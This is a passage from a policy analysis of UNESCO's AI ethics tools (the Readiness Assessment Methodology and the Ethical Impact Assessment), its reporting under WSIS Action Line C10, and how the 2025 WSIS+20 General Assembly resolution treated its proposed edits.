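UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) describes a similar exercise for AI. UNESCO's secretariat designed it with a group of more than 20 experts and launched it in Prague in December 2022. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment, with support from a national team of officials, academics, companies, civil society and UNESCO staff.

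The consultant starts with general questions, such as whether the government plans to implement the Recommendation. Another is whether it tells people when AI systems profile them or make decisions about them in public services. This tests one of the Recommendation's more practical provisions. The remaining questions come under five dimensions:

- Legal and regulatory: Does the country have an AI strategy, with a budget and a body in charge of it? Has it passed any rules on AI, and if not, why not?
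- Social and cultural: inclusion, public trust, the environment, health and culture.
- Scientific and educational: research spending, skilled staff, work on ethical AI and public access to courses.
- Economic: the labour market, investment and output.
- Technological and infrastructural: connectivity, technical standards, computing power and the quality of national statistics.

Consultants can answer many of the legal questions by finding a document, so a country could do well with a strategy that nobody follows. UNESCO tries to prevent this with follow-up questions, such as whether anyone has assessed how well the strategy works. It also encourages consultants to add details that the questionnaire does not cover. But it accepts that they may be unable to answer everything, and it adapts each assessment to the money available.

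The consultant's answers lead to a country report and a "roadmap" of next steps, which UNESCO's experts draw up with the country. UNESCO says that it does not rank countries here either, though it allows for comparisons on particular topics. Others may still compare countries, as Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* does when it describes El Salvador as a regional leader in AI readiness because of its laws.

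UNESCO stated in its submission to the CSTD that "almost 60 countries" were working with it on the RAM and the EIA. That figure includes countries at every stage, not just those with finished reports. Several reports have come out since, including UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) in November 2025 and India's at a summit in New Delhi in 2026. Egypt's ministry of communications held a launch for its report before the public could read it, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report* (2025).

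Cambodia's findings are typical of a country at an early stage. The summary in OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) credits the government with taking part in regional talks on AI and preparing a data protection law, a cybersecurity law and guidelines on AI ethics. But Cambodia had no finished AI strategy, and responsibility was split between institutions. A government could probably have worked out most of this itself, but a RAM report is useful because it records the gaps in one place, where ministries, donors and journalists can refer to them.

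Governments play a large part in these reports. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India's ministry of electronics and information technology presented the Indian report jointly with UNESCO, and that the government's own AI programme helped develop it. The ministry is more likely to use a report it helped produce, but it is also well placed to discourage harsh criticism.

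### The Ethical Impact Assessment

If a welfare ministry wanted software to flag suspicious claims, a RAM assessment would cover the country's laws on data and discrimination. An EIA would be much closer to the decisions that affect people, because it would cover the program itself, including whom it might wrongly accuse and how they could challenge the result.

Far less is known about the use of UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment than about the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM). UNESCO's figure of almost 60 countries combines the two tools, so it doesn't show how many systems anyone has assessed, or whether any ministry has changed or dropped one as a result. Brazil clearly needs such assessments, since Cetic.br found no public mechanism there for assessing the risks of algorithms. Consultants who carry out a RAM assessment also check whether the national strategy requires impact assessments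 before certain systems go into use, but a country could require these without using UNESCO's version.

### Influence on laws and policies

UNESCO makes its strongest claim about Chile, which it says used "the recommendations to inform national legislation". It also says that early RAM results contributed to AI policies or strategies in Chile, Gabon, Morocco, Mozambique and Senegal. UNESCO does not name the Chilean law or the provisions that came from its advice in its submission, so "inform" could mean that legislators copied a clause or merely that they had read a report.

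The claims for ROAM-X show how this kind of wording can change from one speech to the next. In December 2024, Jelassi said the assessment in Argentina had led the research team to draft a proposed data protection law. In June 2025, he said it had "informed a legislation to reform data protection laws". He did not say in either speech that Argentina had passed any legislation.

His example from Paraguay, where the national statistics office began to collect digital data broken down by group, is more modest and easier to believe. Researchers doing an assessment would notice missing data early, and a statistics office can fix the problem without a new law.

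Officials in Fiji had spent eight months consulting on a national digital strategy without discovering that two-thirds of government departments did not know it existed. The problem emerged at a ROAM-X workshop in 2025, according to Anriette Esterhuysen, a South African specialist in internet policy who helped to develop the indicators.

New laws are harder to trace to UNESCO because governments have other sources of advice. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, while many governments were working on their own rules. Legislators can take definitions, prohibitions and penalties from the Act, whereas the Recommendation has no penalties and leaves many terms undefined. UNDP also runs its own national AI assessments and had completed 26 by July 2026, according to its *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026). These influences can overlap, as when the EU paid for Egypt's RAM assessment.

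Domestic politics also affect AI laws. Cetic.br traces the text of Brazil's AI bill to a commission of jurists appointed by the Senate, and notes complaints from civil society that business had too much influence on it. A law passed after an assessment is weak evidence that the assessment shaped it, because governments that volunteer for one are often planning to legislate anyway. Showing influence would require more specific evidence, such as a clause that matches a RAM recommendation and has no counterpart in the EU Act, or a statement by the drafters.

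UNESCO could reply that this is the wrong test. It introduced the ROAM-X indicators as a means of "diagnosis", and it describes the RAM as a way to find gaps and build a country's capacity to deal with them. By that standard, the workshop in Fiji succeeded even if the government does nothing further. This is a reasonable defence of the tools, but it weakens the claim in UNESCO's submission that use of the RAM and EIA is evidence of "strong implementation momentum" for the Recommendation. A government can complete a RAM assessment, and so learn how ready it is to implement the Recommendation, without going on to implement it.

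The reports that member states owe UNESCO on the Recommendation could fill part of this gap. They should cover every member, including governments that would never invite a consultant to examine them. They are due roughly every four years, so the first round would fall around the end of 2025, after UNESCO had made its submission to the CSTD. However, governments write these reports about themselves. The reports are a good source on whether a country has passed a law or set up an ethics committee, but a poor one on whether its police use AI for mass surveillance.

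## What UNESCO reported and what the 2025 UN review adopted

UNESCO reports to the rest of the UN on its work under C10, and since 2022 most of that reporting has concerned AI. In 2025 governments held a twenty-year review of WSIS, which the UN calls WSIS+20. UNESCO asked them to mention the Recommendation in the outcome, but they did not.

### Sessions at the WSIS Forum

UNESCO brought the Recommendation to the WSIS Forum about six months after its member states adopted it. UNESCO's programme entry, *WSIS Action Line C10* (2022), announces a "high-level interaction on implementing ethical AI globally" for 2 June 2022. UNESCO scheduled an hour and three quarters, mostly to discuss the RAM and the EIA, which it was still developing. The session was labelled C10, but its description doesn't mention the summit or explain how this work carried out the action line.

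UNESCO gave an explanation two years later in *WSIS Action Line C10* (2024), the entry for a 45-minute session on 29 May. It wrote that its work on AI ethics was "closely aligned with the WSIS objectives and process" because the work promotes universally held values (as C10 does), shares the summit's vision of an information society centred on people, and involves companies, academics and civil society as well as governments.

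These similarities are real, but UNESCO could claim them for most of its programmes, and they don't show that the work came from C10. In the same entry, UNESCO also overstated the Recommendation's force, writing that it "mandates" that AI systems and their developers follow ethical principles, although it is not binding.

The speakers UNESCO listed for 2022 and 2024 came from research institutes, non-profit and international organisations, UNESCO itself, and companies such as Microsoft and Rolls-Royce. None represented a national government, although most of the Recommendation's provisions are for governments to carry out.

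UNESCO's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2025) lists the title "Ethics in AI: Shaping a Human-Centred Future in the Digital Age" for 10 July 2025. According to WSIS, the entry for July 2026 has only the name of the action line, which does not mention AI. That title allowed for other subjects, though a title is weak evidence of what people discussed.

UNESCO also runs the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which it counts as work under C10. The 2026 Forum took place in Riyadh in September and produced a declaration.

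### The milestones UNESCO lists

UNESCO listed its main achievements under C10 in its 2024 slides for ITU's *WSIS+20 Review Action Lines Milestones, Challenges and Emerging Trends beyond 2025*. It repeated the list, with short explanations, in its submission to the CSTD:

- 1998: UNESCO set up COMEST.
- 2003: its member states adopted a declaration on human genetic data.
- 2005: they adopted a declaration on bioethics and human rights.
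- 2017: they adopted a recommendation on science and scientific researchers.
- 2021: they adopted the Recommendation.
- 2022 to 2024: UNESCO introduced the RAM, the EIA and several networks, including a business council that Microsoft and Telefónica chair together.
- From 2024: it worked on a recommendation on neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter activity in the brain and nerves. Member states adopted this in November 2025.

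In the submission, UNESCO swapped the dates of the two declarations, and it seems to have made the same mistake in the slides. Member states adopted the declaration on genetic data in October 2003, two months before the summit first met, and COMEST is older still, so neither can be follow-up to the summit.

The bioethics declaration falls between the two meetings of the summit, but it is about medicine and the life sciences. The 2017 text replaced a 1974 recommendation on scientific researchers. In its slides, UNESCO attributed its neurotechnology work to its "mandate to pursue reflection and debate on the ethics of science and technology", which is separate from WSIS. That leaves the Recommendation and the tools that came with it. UNESCO cited the summit when it briefed the Recommendation's drafters in 2020, but the proposal for the Recommendation came from COMEST.

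UNESCO lists nothing between 2005 and 2017, when it did most of the work that clearly came from C10, such as the regional conferences, the draft Code and the study that led to the ROAM principles. A reader of the list would think C10 had always been about the ethics of science, when for its first decade it was mainly about the internet.

In UNESCO's defence, the CSTD asked broadly about both "direct implementation" of the summit's outcomes and "related areas of digital development". UNESCO fairly described COMEST as groundwork and the genetic data declaration as relevant because it protects sensitive personal information. The list works as a history of UNESCO's ethics programme, but only part of it is evidence of what WSIS caused.

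### Whether C10 has shrunk to AI

Nearly all the achievements UNESCO reported to the CSTD under C10 concern AI. In the slides, its account of how the context had changed covered only AI, including the growth of private investment and the number of bills in national parliaments. UNESCO also named big data and the Internet of Things as "recent advancements" that raised ethical concerns, ten years after it had first reported them as new, but it reported no achievements on either.

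To justify this emphasis, UNESCO argued in its submission that AI is "centrally embedded in a wider range of digital and automation-based technologies", so the Recommendation has "a substantial influence on the entire digital development agenda". In its 2024 session entry, it added that AI was increasingly producing online content as well as helping people to produce it. UNESCO also listed the Recommendation as an achievement under C8, on cultural diversity, and mentioned it in its account of e-science.

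The argument is right that rules for AI reach many of the technologies that people in 2003 called ICTs, since companies use AI to rank search results, choose what people see on social media and decide who gets a loan. This makes the Recommendation relevant to those technologies, but it doesn't show that the Recommendation influenced them. For that, someone would have to have changed one of the technologies, or the law on it, because of the Recommendation.

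Many of the problems in C10 also have little to do with AI. A hospital that leaves patient records on an open server has failed to protect personal data whether or not it uses AI, and a man can blackmail a child through a messaging app without using AI. Governments named child abuse, trafficking and racist violence in C10, but UNESCO reported no work on these under that action line.

UNESCO does work on some of these subjects under other action lines. In 2023 it published guidelines for the governance of digital platforms, partly to counter hate speech, after consultations that drew more than 10,000 comments from 134 countries. It reported the guidelines under C9, the action line on media. UNESCO's reporting on C10 has therefore narrowed more than its work has. Dividing subjects between action lines is reasonable, but it makes the C10 reports a poor guide to UNESCO's work on ethics online,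 and no one is accountable for the parts of C10 that aren't reported under any action line.

UNESCO advised the CSTD to integrate ethics "across all action lines" instead of treating it separately, because a separate line risked making ethics an afterthought. It also proposed revising the action lines to deal with new problems. The advice to integrate ethics was unusual because UNESCO itself facilitated the separate line. It fits the argument that AI is everywhere, but it would be easier to follow if UNESCO had shown what ethics work on rural connectivity or online banking, for example, would involve.

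### The edits UNESCO proposed

The General Assembly planned to end the review with a resolution in December 2025. Its negotiators began with a "zero draft", and on 3 October UNESCO sent them a marked-up version, *WSIS+20 Outcome document Zero Draft* (2025). Two of UNESCO's changes directly concern the subject of this report.

The first was to replace "Information Society" with "Information and Knowledge Societies". UNESCO made this change in the opening commitment and in the heading of the section on human rights and ethics, but left the old term in many other paragraphs. The new term had some precedent. UNESCO had pointed out to the CSTD that the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development refers to knowledge societies, not the information society.

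The second change concerned the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. The paragraph on AI began by reaffirming the Compact's approach to governing AI. UNESCO added a sentence commending the Compact's commitment to fair and inclusive approaches to AI and its "support for relevant frameworks such as" the Recommendation.

That is stronger than the Compact's wording. In the Compact, governments promised to respect international law and to take into account other relevant frameworks, with the Recommendation as an example. A government can take a text into account and then decide not to follow it. UNESCO had gone further in its submission to the CSTD, writing that the Compact referred to the Recommendation as "a key instrument on AI governance". The whole UN membership recognized the Recommendation in the Compact but did not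 endorse it.

UNESCO put its proposed sentence in the section on AI, not the section on ethics. If governments had accepted it, they would have linked the Recommendation to the Compact. UNESCO did not ask them to say that the Recommendation carried out C10.

It did ask for several other mentions of its own work. In its version of the draft, governments would also have:

- called for faster implementation of UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on open science
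- taken note of its guidelines on digital platforms
- invited the UN to help countries use its framework of digital skills for civil servants
- welcomed a set of tools on data governance that a working group co-chaired by UNESCO had produced

### What governments adopted

Governments adopted resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), on 17 December 2025. None of its 127 paragraphs mentions the Recommendation, the other UNESCO texts and tools listed above, or knowledge societies. Governments kept the term "information society" throughout, as they had in 2003.

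UNESCO's sentence had disappeared by the first revised draft, which the UN General Assembly had before it on 7 November. It did not return in the Assembly's second revision on 3 December, and it is not in the AI sections of the United Nations' last two revisions, dated 11 December and 13 December (United Nations, 2025). The table shows how the AI section changed.

| Text | The Compact's approach to AI | Who should organise training and fellowships on AI |
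|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's edits, 3 October | "Reaffirm", and commend its support for frameworks such as the Recommendation | The Secretary-General, or a UN agency of his choice |
| First revision, 7 November | "Reaffirm" | The Secretary-General |
| Second revision, 3 December | "Reaffirm" | The UN's inter-agency group on AI |
| Third revision, 11 December | "Reaffirm" | The action line facilitators and the inter-agency group |
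| Fourth revision, 13 December | "Note" | The inter-agency group, after consulting the facilitators |
| Resolution, 17 December | "Note" | The inter-agency group, after consulting the facilitators |

The change from "reaffirm" to "note" matters because "note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval in General Assembly resolutions. In paragraph 84, then, governments acknowledged that the Compact had dealt with AI governance but did not recommit to its approach. The WSIS outcome is now linked to the Recommendation indirectly, because governments noted the Compact, in which they had promised to take the Recommendation into account.

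The change probably had little to do with the Recommendation. Negotiators had dropped UNESCO's sentence at least a month earlier, while they were still reaffirming the Compact's approach. They also weakened other references to the Compact. Between the third and fourth revisions, they changed "reaffirm" to "note" for its approach to data as well. The preamble to the second revision reaffirmed the Compact by name, but in the final preamble governments only welcomed the meeting at which they had adopted it.

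The drafts give the wording but not the reasons for it, so they don't show whether any government objected to the Recommendation. Governments had no general rule against naming voluntary texts, since they called on companies to apply the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and took note of guidelines from NETmundial+10, a 2024 conference on internet governance.

The omission has no legal effect, since the Recommendation would have remained voluntary either way. But a mention would have given UNESCO a General Assembly text to cite for its claim that the Recommendation is WSIS follow-up. That claim still depends mainly on UNESCO's own statements.

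### What UNESCO kept and gained

UNESCO had more success with the structure of WSIS than with its own texts. Governments reaffirmed the action lines twice. In paragraph 18, which they added after the second revision, they called the lines "the main framework" for turning the summit's vision into results. They did not take up the proposal to revise the lines, so C10 keeps its 2003 wording and UNESCO remains its facilitator.

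Governments also kept a section headed "Human rights and ethical dimensions of the information society". Almost all of its 13 paragraphs are about rights, covering free expression, privacy, internet shutdowns, the media, women and children. Neither "ethics" nor "ethical" appears anywhere in the resolution outside that heading. Some delegations had feared in 2021 that ethics might displace human rights law, but here the opposite happened.

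In the 2025 review, governments expressed concern about surveillance that undermines privacy. They called on states to use such technology only in accordance with human rights law, which requires surveillance to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. They did not repeat the statement in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation that no one should use AI for mass surveillance. The newer wording rules out less, but it gives courts and campaigners clearer tests to apply.

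Governments did address some of the abuses in C10 that the Recommendation neglects, but under a different action line, security. In paragraph 57 they recognised an urgent need to counter hate speech and child sexual exploitation and abuse, and promised measures to reduce the risks and help victims obtain redress.

Paragraph 112 corresponds to part of UNESCO's advice on integrating ethics. In it, governments wrote that human rights are important in carrying out every action line and asked facilitators to make gender equality a core theme of their work, but they did not extend this to ethics in general.

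The resolution names UNESCO twice. In the preamble, governments list UNESCO's June 2025 consultations among the work they built on. In paragraph 110, they acknowledge that UNESCO helped establish the WSIS Forum with ITU and two other agencies, and ask for it to continue every year.

In paragraph 86, governments also gave a new task to the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which UNESCO co-chairs with ITU and which has nearly 50 UN bodies as members. They asked the group to map the UN's existing training on AI, find the gaps and address them, including through a fellowship for government officials and research programmes. The group was to report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN meeting, in 2026.

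This gives UNESCO some influence over what officials learn about AI, and a course could easily cover the Recommendation. But governments gave the job to the whole group, did not ask it to teach ethics, and told it to draw on what the UN already had. They had shown interest in such a fellowship before the drafts mentioned the group, so the task does not show that they had accepted UNESCO's approach to AI.

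### The road maps due in 2027

In paragraph 113, governments asked every facilitator to prepare a "targeted and result-oriented" road map for its action line. Each road map must connect the line to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to commitments in the Compact, and include possible targets and ways to measure progress. Facilitators are to work with the UN Group on the Information Society and report to the CSTD at its 2027 session. Governments also asked the Group for a joint road map for WSIS and the Compact, due at the CSTD in 2026.

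This is a big change for C10, because governments set no targets for it in 2003. UNESCO will have to decide what counts as progress on ethics. The easiest measure would be the number of countries that have completed a RAM assessment, but that would mostly measure UNESCO's own activity. It would be more useful to count countries that require an impact assessment before a public body uses AI to make decisions about people, or that let people challenge those decisions. For the rest of C10, UNESCO could measure how often data protection authorities act on complaints, or how quickly platforms remove images of child abuse.

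The requirement to link each line to the Compact also gives UNESCO another chance to connect the Recommendation with C10. Governments named the Recommendation in the Compact's commitments on AI, so UNESCO can legitimately include it in the road map even though they left it out of the resolution. But if UNESCO fills the road map with AI, what has been a habit in its reporting will become the official plan for the line.

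UNESCO will have to do this with its existing mandate and resources, on the same terms as in 2006. It will also face less frequent scrutiny, because governments replaced the yearly progress report on WSIS with one every two years and will not hold another full review until 2035.
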